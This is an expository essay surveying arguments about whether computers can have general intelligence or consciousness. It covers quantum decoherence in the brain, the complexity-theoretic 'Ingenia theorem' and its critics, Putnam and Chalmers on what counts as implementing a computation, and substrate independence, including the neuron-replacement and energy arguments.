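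The physicist Max Tegmark (2000), in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that brains are too warm and wet for superpositions to last long enough to play a part in thought. Contact with the surroundings destroys the distinctive effects of a superposition, a process called decoherence. Tegmark estimated that decoherence would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that was both firing and not firing. The brain processes involved in thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long as decoherence in a microtubule.

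Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* that Tegmark had assumed superposed states much further apart than those in the theory. They calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short, but argued that shielding by ordered water and the gel around a microtubule might extend this to 10 to 100 milliseconds. They proposed this shielding on theoretical grounds and did not measure it in a living neuron.

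More recently, defenders of the theory have cited an experiment on rats. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Michael Wiest, who led the work, argued in 2025 that this and other results support a quantum basis for consciousness. The result suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. But microtubules also have ordinary functions in neurons that the drug could affect, and the experiment didn't detect any quantum state.

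Even clear proof of long-lived superpositions in neurons would not show that computers cannot match the brain. Deutsch's work implies that a computer can calculate what ordinary quantum systems do, though it may need an impractical amount of time. Penrose's argument also requires the collapse of superpositions to be uncomputable, and neither the rat experiment nor the dispute over decoherence is evidence about that. He believed the collapse was uncomputable mainly because of the argument from Gödel's theorem.

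### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant for the sake of argument that human cognition is computation. It follows that a program with human-like behaviour exists, and their claim is that nobody could find it by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who trains a machine on examples of human behaviour under ideal conditions. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

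Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, and the examples come from a probability distribution, D. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s is human-like in situation s. Ingenia's problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit K, for which

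Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, which is 1 per cent if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia is also allowed to fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

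The paper's "Ingenia theorem" is that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. More exactly, van Rooij and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

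The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples, each consisting of a string of digits and a label that is either 0 or 1. The solver also has a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could solve it as follows:

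1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on the samples to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will eventually find a program that beats chance; otherwise, there is none to find. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist.

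van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind. Guest put it more strongly to the public. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever* quotes her as saying that there will never be enough computing power to create general intelligence by machine learning, because natural resources would run out long before.

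### What the theorem is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. When the original paper introduces the problem, D describes human behaviour, but in the proof D can be any distribution from which a fast program could draw samples. The labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can see a pattern in the output. The reduction rules out a learning method that works on every such distribution, but not one that is excellent on human behaviour and useless on hash functions. Computer scientists have known at least since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples.

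The proof uses no facts about human beings, so it would work equally well for other subjects. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of images, and gets a proof that learning to label them is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Labelling photographs is a narrow task with a fixed list of answers, and so much easier than behaving like a human, but this difference does not save the proof, because the reduction itself uses only two labels.

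The low standard for success also suggests that the problem is hard only because the method must handle distributions with no easy cases, not because of human behaviour. Suppose one situation in a hundred is a greeting, and a random behaviour has one chance in a million of being appropriate. A program that returned greetings and guessed at everything else would be right about 1 per cent of the time, ten thousand times better than chance. Nobody would call this program a mind, but it would meet the standard as long as greetings did not become vanishingly rare in longer situations.

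Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. He thinks that anyone repairing the proof must first define "human-like" and the distribution of human behaviour mathematically. They must also account for a learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, usually apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so what they learn about an ear in one corner helps them recognise an ear in another. No bias helps with every problem, but the right one can make a particular problem much easier. Evolution produced human brains without being able to solve arbitrary learning problems, although it had far more time than any engineer has.

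One possible repair relies on people being able to carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including some whose outputs no machine could learn to predict. Guerzhoy considers a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once. No machine could learn to predict her coded messages without the pad, but no other person could either, and we don't think people unintelligent because they can't guess each other's keys.

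Van Rooij has argued in the theorem's defence that D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to draw samples from it. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little, since it would allow a distribution in which people mostly spoke in ungrammatical strings of symbols. Van Rooij and Guest still hold that AI systems cannot scale. The original paper attributes the systems' apparent successes to a lack of critical testing by researchers. That may be right about particular systems, but the theorem doesn't show it, so it needs evidence from tests.

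### Whether the brain is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2023) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the obstacle is the complexity of the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which in brief is this:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
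2. To emulate it, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The system is complex, and such models of complex systems are mathematically impossible.
4. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Averages over time and space lose essential information about a complex system, and its next step can depend on its distant past as well as its present state. Conversation is an example, because a person's reply may depend on something her friend said a year ago. Landgrebe and Smith consider turbulence one of the simplest cases.

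Rapaport thinks the word "impossible" in the third premise is ambiguous. It might mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning. They compare their result to the proof that no program solves the halting problem, but they don't give a proof of that kind. They often write that "existing" mathematics is inadequate, and they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about physics.

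The properties on their list are not obviously barriers to a computer. A program can deal with a long history by keeping a record of it. Engineers compute turbulent flows by solving the equations of fluid motion in small time steps, as with the neuron in the previous section. Large, fast flows require so much computation that engineers have to approximate them, but only because they lack the compute. Landgrebe and Smith object that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. As with chaos, this would stop engineers from predicting what a particular brain will do, but it needn't stop them from building an intelligent machine.

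Rapaport objects most of all to the demand for perfection. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have never had it, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents would be an improvement. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that a machine might miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people do both.

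The first premise is open to doubt for a similar reason. A machine could do what a brain does without working as a brain does, so modelling a whole brain may be unnecessary. Rapaport also argues that incomplete models are an advantage. He follows the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith in saying that anyone who thinks about the world has to ignore most of it, because a person who considered everything would never act.

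Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation taken as a whole. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he agreed with them that it didn't understand what it was saying.

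## When a physical system really carries out a computation

Putnam and Searle raised the problem of what it means for an object to run a program, which would remain even if somebody found a program for general intelligence. If every object runs every computation, then a rock runs whichever computation computational functionalists think is enough for a mind, so they must either accept that rocks have minds or give up their theory. Putnam, who had done much to start functionalism, concluded that they should give it up.

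The problem does not affect the question about behaviour, because a rock cannot keep accounts, whatever program we attribute to it. But if everything runs the program, the program cannot explain why a brain thinks and a rock does not. Functionalists therefore need an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it really carries out.

### A rock that checks parity

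Putnam published his argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) examines it step by step. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for what it does next in each one. The parity program, for example, reads binary digits and keeps track of whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s. It starts in the state Even, changes state when it reads a 1, stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and displays nothing.

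Suppose a lamp signals the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 at one-minute intervals, flashing for 1 and staying dark for 0, while a rock beside it warms in the sun:

| Time | Digit just read | Program's state | Rock's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | none | Even | 20.0 °C |
| 12:01 | 1 | Odd | 20.1 °C |
| 12:02 | 0 | Odd | 20.2 °C |
| 12:03 | 1 | Even | 20.3 °C |
| 12:04 | 1 | Odd | 20.4 °C |

Let 20.0 and 20.3 degrees count as Even, and 20.1, 20.2 and 20.4 degrees as Odd. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order and finishes in Odd, which is correct because 1011 contains three 1s.

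The same trick works for other programs and objects. If an object never returns to exactly the same physical state, it is in a new state at each step, and a philosopher can give that state whatever label the program requires. Putnam argued that ordinary objects never repeat a state because radiation from natural clocks is always reaching them. His claim that every object implements every automaton covers only automata *without inputs*. If an automaton has inputs and outputs, he claimed that any object with the right outward responses implements it, however complicated the automaton is inside. Searle similarly thought his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar.

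Many people at first find a state unnatural if it covers 20.0 and 20.3 degrees but not the temperatures between them. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he doubts that anyone can draw a workable, objective line between natural and unnatural states.

### What the rock would have done

The mapping fits one series of digits on one sunny day. If the second digit had been 1, the program would have returned to Even at 12:02, but the rock would still have been at 20.2 degrees, which counts as Odd. The mapping could also have failed with the original digits if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, because the rock might have stayed at 20.1 degrees and never returned to Even.

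Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993, proposes that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Each rule of an automaton has the form

(S, I) → (S′, O)

which means that in state S, with input I, the automaton goes to state S′ and produces output O. A physical system implements the automaton if there is a mapping from its states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's that makes every rule true of it. Whenever the system is in a state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O. This has to hold for rules that never come into play, and however the system got into the state.

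The parity program has four rules, one for each combination of state and digit. The series 1011 uses only three of them, because the program never reads a 0 while in Even. Anyone can test the fourth by leaving the lamp dark when the rock is at 20.0 degrees. Under that rule the rock should stay in Even, but the sun warms it to 20.1 degrees, which is Odd.

A chip passes the test. In a simple circuit, a memory cell holds a high voltage for Odd and a low one for Even, and a few transistors combine this voltage with the incoming digit to set the cell's next voltage. An engineer can put the cell in either state, send either digit and get the right result in all four cases. She uses a mapping too, but she can write it down before she knows which digits will arrive, whereas the philosopher with the rock has to work out the program's states first and then label the temperatures to match.

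Intelligence depends partly on what a system would have done in other circumstances, since an intelligent being adapts to its situation. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does but would not be a cognitive system.

It is less clear why unused possibilities should matter to consciousness. Suppose a version of the parity chip has a separate connection for each rule, and the engineer cuts the one for reading a 0 in Even. If she then sends 1011, which never uses that connection, every voltage is the same as before, but the chip no longer implements the program. If a vast circuit of this kind were conscious, cutting an idle connection could apparently change or end its experience without changing its physical activity. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin used an elaborate case of this sort to argue that the mind is not based on computation.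 Chalmers acknowledges the problem but leaves it for another occasion. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes it among fourteen kinds of objection to conscious digital machines.

### Repairing the argument

Chalmers also found two ways to rescue Putnam's argument, the first of which applies to automata without inputs. It requires an object with a clock, which is a part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which is a part that stays at whatever setting it is given. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the extra dial settings supply physical states for any of the automaton's states that the actual run misses. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Since most objects probably contain both, this part of Putnam's result holds almost unchanged. But it does little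 harm to functionalism, because an automaton without inputs can only follow a fixed path from wherever it starts, and nobody would expect that to describe a mind.

The second repair gives the object a record of its inputs. Suppose a mason cuts a long notch in the rock for every 1 and a short notch for every 0. A row with an odd number of long notches counts as Odd, and any other row counts as Even. All four rules now hold, because each new long notch switches the row between Even and Odd, and a short notch never does. By the definition above, the rock implements the parity program, although the mason is only writing down the digits. In a stranger example from Chalmers, a device that always displays 0 implements a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then displays 0 regardless, as long as the device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

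His solution is to describe minds with a more demanding kind of automaton, which he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state has many parts. Each part has its own rule, which may depend on the other parts, and must correspond to a separate region of the physical system.

A two-digit binary counter shows the difference. It goes from 00 to 01, 10 and 11 as 1s arrive, then back to 00. The left digit changes only if the right digit is 1 when another 1 arrives. In a chip, each digit has its own memory cell. If the counter is at 01 and an engineer resets the right digit to 0, the next 1 brings the counter back to 01 instead of moving it to 10.

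Suppose a rock has two rows of notches, one for each digit, and the mason records every input in both. After the first 1, he changes the right row so that it stands for 0. When he records the next 1, the left row has two long notches, so it stands for 1 when it should stand for 0. This happens because changes to the right row don't affect the left row.

The number of conditions rises very quickly with the number of parts. An automaton with 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, each of which must reliably lead to the right successor. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies all these conditions at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He admits that nobody can prove a wall doesn't satisfy them, since every proton might have endless inner detail. But anyone who claims that a wall does satisfy them needs a very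 strong argument.

The definition still admits one kind of false implementation. If every part of the system recorded the full contents of every other part at each step, a philosopher could again label the results however she liked. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. No such system could run for long in our universe, but Chalmers thinks a good definition should exclude it anyway. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition and leaves the details as an open problem.

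Every object still implements some computation, even if only a single-state automaton, and a laptop implements many at once. Chalmers considers this harmless. A stomach implements some computation while it digests a meal, but that computation isn't what makes it digest, since a computer could implement the same one without breaking down any food. Functionalists claim that minds are different because the right computation would produce a mind in any system that implemented it. That claim needs a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from a definition of implementation.

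### Computing mechanisms

Piccinini excludes the rock in another way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises his account, on which a computing system is a mechanism organised to manipulate certain states according to rules. Other materials must be able to follow the same rules, so that gears could do the job of voltages. The way the mechanism responds to its states determines which of them count as the same digit. If a chip's transistors respond to 4.9 volts exactly as they do to 5, the two voltages are the same digit, whatever anyone calls them. A rock warming in the sun has no parts that work together to process digits, so on this account it computes nothing, whereas Chalmers would say that it implements a few trivial computations. Miłkowski (2011) makes a related criticism of Chalmers. He argues that combinatorial-state automata are too narrow to explain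 behaviour because they leave out physical properties such as timing, which Newell and Simon's standard for general intelligence takes into account.

### Whether computation needs an interpreter

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle asked whether a brain is itself a computer, rather than whether a computer could simulate one. He doubted that the question had a clear answer, mainly because he thought that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one. He had meant the Chinese room to show that symbols don't have meaning by themselves, and in The New York Review of Books he added that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. Preston notes that Searle considered this a deeper problem than the wall, and thought that stricter definitions of computation would not solve it. In a passage that Miller quotes on his blog, Searle grants that scientists might discover a pattern of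 events in his brain that matched the running of a text editor.

This concession makes the dispute partly about the word "computation". If the pattern included the right causal connections, Chalmers would call it an implementation. Searle can reserve the word for symbols that someone interprets, but functionalists can then drop it and say that the causal pattern is enough for a mind.

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument about consciousness in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), though he states that his findings do not represent his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). He accepts that a transistor can settle into a stable voltage without anyone's help, but argues that only a conscious being, whom he calls a mapmaker, can make that voltage a symbol from a finite alphabet. For example, a rise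 from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but the computational description ignores it because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so cannot produce it. He doesn't deny that a computer could have general intelligence, but he expects such a computer to be a powerful tool that feels nothing.

The example of the two voltages doesn't support his conclusion. An engineer chose the threshold when she designed the chip, but the next transistor now responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts the same way whether or not anyone is thinking about it. Lerchner says that a logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a physical threshold. He seems to accept that the chip has the causal structure Chalmers's definition requires, but to deny that this is computation because he takes a computation's abstract states to be concepts in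 somebody's mind, such as "red". But Chalmers's definition doesn't require the states to mean anything. An engineer could build a Turing machine whose rules were chosen at random and meant nothing to anyone, and still check that it followed them.

Lerchner has a better example, a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Nothing in the device determines whether the series represents a melody, the same melody backwards or a list of share prices. He is right, and the point applies even to a working circuit. Suppose a gate's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1, the gate computes AND, so its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, the same gate computes OR, so its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the physics makes either reading the correct one. This would refute a theory on which a chip's experience depended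 on how people read its voltages. But the gate's causal pattern is the same under both readings, and a functionalist can say that a mind depends on that pattern.

Ma and Kanai defend a view of this kind. They propose two conditions that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for explaining consciousness. First, the property must stay the same when the system's variables are renamed, just as a triangle keeps its angles when the names of the axes are swapped. Second, it must belong to a system whose variables constrain one another, and this organisation must be evident in how the system responds when one of them is changed. A metal strip that bends as it warms meets the first condition but not the second, because it has only one relevant variable. A lookup table, which stores an answer for every input, fails the second condition even if its answers match those of a system that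 works them out. Ma and Kanai do not claim that a system meeting both conditions is conscious.

Ma and Kanai concede that a scientist still has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. She might describe a brain by single neurons or by whole populations of them. They reply that these choices, unlike labels, can be wrong. Sorting the parity chip's states by temperature would give bad predictions of how it responds to digits, while calling its high voltage 0 changes no prediction. This is a good reply to the claim that all computational descriptions are arbitrary, but the choice of description still depends partly on the scientist. Ma and Kanai would use a mathematical measure to select the right level of detail once she has made her other choices, but they accept that different measures can give different levels for the same system.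 An engineer can use several descriptions of one chip, but a theory of consciousness has to justify preferring one, because whether a system feels anything presumably doesn't depend on which measure a scientist picks.

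## Substrate independence and the arguments about it

Substrate independence is the claim that having a mind, or a given mental capacity, depends on a system's organisation and not on its material. On Chalmers's account of implementation, a chip and a brain can have the same causal organisation despite their different materials. If substrate independence is true, silicon is as good as nerve tissue, provided that someone can give it the right organisation. Many of the best objections concern whether that can be done.

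### How much freedom of material

People use "substrate independence" for claims of three different strengths. The strongest is that any material can support intelligence. Hardly anyone can believe this literally, because the parts of a gas, for example, don't stay in place long enough for anyone to organise them. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2022) argues that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow, fragile and energy-intensive to be useful.

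A more moderate claim is that several materials will do, as long as they can support the right organisation. Most functionalists mean something like this, and they usually assume that silicon is one of those materials.

The most cautious claim is that organisation determines whether something has a mind, but only materials very like neurons can have the right organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this is compatible even with the principle Chalmers defends, since the laws of nature might prevent anything except neurons and their supporting cells from being organised in the right way. Someone who believes this agrees with functionalists about what a mind is but denies that a computer can have one.

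Multiple realizability differs slightly from substrate independence. It is the claim that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the common example. The claim doesn't specify what makes this possible. Suppose that pain required an electromagnetic field of a certain shape, and that both nerve cells and some future gel could produce one. Pain would then be multiply realizable, but a chip with the organisation of a brain and the wrong field would feel no pain. Conversely, organisation might be all that matters even if only one material could have the required organisation.

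Computational functionalism adds that the organisation must be computational. A mousetrap can be made of wood, steel or plastic, but a program alone can't catch mice. If minds were like mousetraps, engineers could build a mind from new materials but couldn't create one by programming a laptop. Campero and colleagues describe two other combinations of views. Someone can believe that consciousness is a matter of computation but that the computation must be analog, which rules out digital computers. Someone can also reject computational functionalism and still think a digital machine could be conscious if its hardware met certain non-computational conditions.

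### Octopuses and models of memory

Putnam defended multiple realizability by arguing that octopuses feel pain without sharing our brain chemistry. He extended the argument to any extraterrestrial that could feel pain, and to every other mental state. If a mental state such as hunger corresponded to different physical states in octopuses and mammals, the view that mental states are brain states would be false. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that this was true of some mental state.

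Whether humans and octopuses can share the same kind of pain despite having different brains depends on how closely one compares them. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, describes an objection from the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale that people describe pain roughly but brains in detail. They argued that a rough description of both would show human and octopus brains to have about as much in common as human and octopus pain, while a detailed description of both would show differences in the pain as well as in the brains.

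A more basic problem with using octopuses as evidence about computers is that their nervous systems, though laid out very differently from ours, are also made of neurons. The example suggests that minds don't need a particular arrangement of brain parts, but they might still need neurons. Extraterrestrials and robots would be better evidence, but Putnam's examples of them were hypothetical.

Another argument for substrate independence is that psychologists can study mental capacities without knowing which cells are involved. They can discover, for example, that people hold only a few unrelated items in mind at once, and that they remember a string of digits better by grouping it into dates. Marr's method of studying the task and the procedure separately from the machinery is a general version of this approach. If such explanations succeed, the neural details may not matter to the capacity.

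Thagard replies that researchers have made substantial progress by connecting vision and other capacities to neural mechanisms. This shows that neural details help to explain how people see, but not that nothing without neurons could see. Nor does ignoring those details show, by itself, that the material doesn't matter. An engineer can describe the load a bridge must carry without mentioning steel, but that doesn't mean she could build the bridge from any material. Working models are better evidence, and Cao accepts that, for a few quite sophisticated capacities, researchers can now simulate the typical responses of a species within a plausible margin of error.

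### Replacing neurons one at a time

The replacement argument is an attempt to get from a brain to a computer in very small steps. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a version in 1980. He imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with circuits, each with the same input–output function as the cell it replaced, and thought the person would most likely go on speaking as before.

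The argument about intelligent behaviour starts with the first replacement. If the device responds to every input as the old neuron would have, its neighbours and the muscles receive the same signals as before. The device must also change with use as the neuron would have, or the person would gradually learn differently. If every device meets both conditions, she will speak and act as she would have anyway after each replacement, and after the last one a network of chips will be doing her job and learning Portuguese.

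Consciousness requires a longer argument, which Chalmers (1995) gives in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers defends the "principle of organizational invariance", that any two systems have the same kind of experience if their organisation is the same in enough detail to determine how they are disposed to behave. For a brain, he thinks describing individual neurons and their effects on each other is probably enough.

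He first supposes that the principle is false and that Robot, a silicon copy of him with the same organisation, feels nothing. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and turn its digital output back into electrical and chemical signals. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly, so they need no converters between them. Chips replace more neurons in each later system until no neurons are left.

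Experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it disappears all at once, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of vision, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Chalmers considers this very implausible, because nothing else in the laws of nature is so abrupt.

The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series, watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only a tepid pink and feels only a twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Experience also fades in people who are dozing off, but so do their behaviour and judgement. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

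Searle suggested that the patient might know what was happening and be unable to say so. She would try to cry out that she was going blind, but would hear her own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her head could constitute this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when she was enjoying the game, and Searle would be unlikely to say that the chips were having the thought.

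Chalmers uses a second thought experiment against the possibility that silicon changes experience without removing it. Suppose that Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so two systems in the series must differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Each time she flipped the switch, the colour the patient saw when looking at an apple would change, but the patient wouldn't notice, even while staring at it.

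Chalmers presents this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. The philosopher Ned Block thinks it assumes what it is supposed to show, according to *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023). Chalmers's suggestion that someone could actually perform the switching experiment makes the objection easy to understand. He predicts that he would report no change and become more convinced of his view. But the circuits guarantee that report whatever happens to his experience, so it would not be evidence.

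His better point is that rational people who pay attention are generally right about their own experience. But we know this only about people with ordinary biological brains, so a critic can doubt that it applies to Joe. The argument does show that this critic has to accept that a perfectly rational person could be completely wrong about his own experience.

Both versions of the argument assume that the replacement device is possible. Chalmers sees no reason in principle why it shouldn't be, since people already have artificial arms and legs. He adds that his principle would hold even if silicon could not do a neuron's job, because it applies only to systems that have the right organisation. This is true, but silicon might then never have that organisation, and the principle would give no reason to expect an intelligent computer.

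### Thagard's argument from energy

Thagard argues that substrate independence is false because thinking takes energy. His first premise, that all real information processing depends on energy, is clearly true. A Turing machine has an endless tape and no power source, but only because it is a mathematical idea.

Thagard's second premise is that energy depends on material substrates. A neuron runs on glucose and a chip on electricity, and neither can use the other's supply directly. But Thagard also says that different forms of energy can be converted into each other. A mill can grind the same flour whether it is powered by a river, the wind or an electric motor.

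Thagard infers from these premises that information processing depends on material substrates, and so that substrate independence is false. The inference works only if "depends on" keeps the same meaning throughout. Nobody denies that information processing needs *some* material, but to refute the moderate claim, Thagard has to show that it needs a *particular* material. He acknowledges that the argument is not strictly deductive, and concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

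Most of his evidence is about efficiency. He cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about the output of a nuclear power station, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Using that much power to run one mind would be impractical, but existing power stations can supply it, so inefficiency doesn't make such a machine impossible.

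His examples of efficient computers also weaken his argument. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, can do some tasks with much less energy than ordinary processors. They save energy by keeping memory close to the processing and sending signals only when necessary. But both kinds of chip are made of silicon, so the difference comes from how engineers arranged the material.

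Thagard's argument is stronger when it concerns speed. An animal that recognises a predator too slowly gets eaten, and fast processing takes more energy, so a shortage of energy can leave an animal without a useful capacity. Newell and Simon included speed in their standard for general intelligence. If no machine that people could power were fast enough, energy would be a real obstacle to intelligent computers, but the obstacle would be a shortage of compute, which better hardware could reduce.

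He also objects to the replacement argument on the grounds that parts don't work in isolation. Surgeons first implanted a Jarvik artificial heart in a person in 1982, and decades later artificial hearts were still only temporary replacements because of problems with rejection, durability and power. Similarly, he argues, chips would be too big for the skull and would run on different timing from the neurons around them. These problems may make the operation impractical, but an artificial heart does pump blood, so the example hardly suggests that only muscle can pump. Chalmers had anticipated the lack of room in the skull and saw no reason why it should affect the principle.

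### What a replacement neuron would have to do

A neuron's best-known outputs are spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, philosophers who developed their views partly in conversation with each other, argue that much more than spikes matters. If only spikes mattered, a chip could replace a neuron by receiving and sending them at the right times.

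Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* starts from metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing maintains itself. This activity happens at the nanometre scale in water, where other molecules strike every large molecule trillions of times a second. Cells work by biasing this motion in useful directions, and their information processing is mixed with the rest of their chemistry. Nitric oxide, for instance, spreads through brain tissue and affects how connections between neurons change, and both neurons and blood vessels release and absorb it. A neuron also changes as it works, so it responds differently when a stimulus is repeated.

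He concludes that Chalmers's replacements would not do the same things as the original cells. They might do similar things, but similarity is a matter of degree, and there is no point at which a copy becomes "perfect". Even a process that takes a millisecond longer in the copy is a tiny difference in function. As chips replace more neurons, the differences add up, both inside the head and in behaviour. A critic can then say that Joe's experience has faded without having to claim that everything else stayed the same.

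Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a neuron's response to an input falls somewhere within a band of possible responses. A chip whose response falls within that band does as well as the neuron reliably could. Godfrey-Smith, who discusses this reply in his 2023 talk, answers that it ignores how neurons change through use, and that the effects compound over time.

Chalmers's reply seems good enough for intelligence. An artificial brain can diverge from the original and still be as clever, as with the chaotic brains discussed earlier. A programmer can also include rules by which its units change with use. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a machine without a metabolism can really perceive, learn and remember, and says that its processing "is not fake, but it's different". His objection is about experience, and he claims only that we have no reason to expect such a machine's experience to be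 like ours.

In the talk, Godfrey-Smith says the biological features he suspects matter include the brain's electrical rhythms, which are slower and more diffuse than the spikes sent from cell to cell and spread across large regions. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed each fruit fly a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the large one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small object more attractive, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with that object's flicker. In earlier work, a similar rhythm weakened when flies were in a sleep-like state.

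Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination of point-to-point signals and large-scale rhythms is central to felt experience. An artificial system could have both, but he thinks it would need new hardware, because an ordinary computer that calculates the rhythms doesn't have them. His view is close to biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on properties of living things. The evidence so far is thin, because the experiments connect the rhythms with attention and nobody knows whether flies feel anything. Block has also raised what Godfrey-Smith calls a good question: if these rhythms are so important, why doesn't the flicker of electric lights have obvious effects on our experience?

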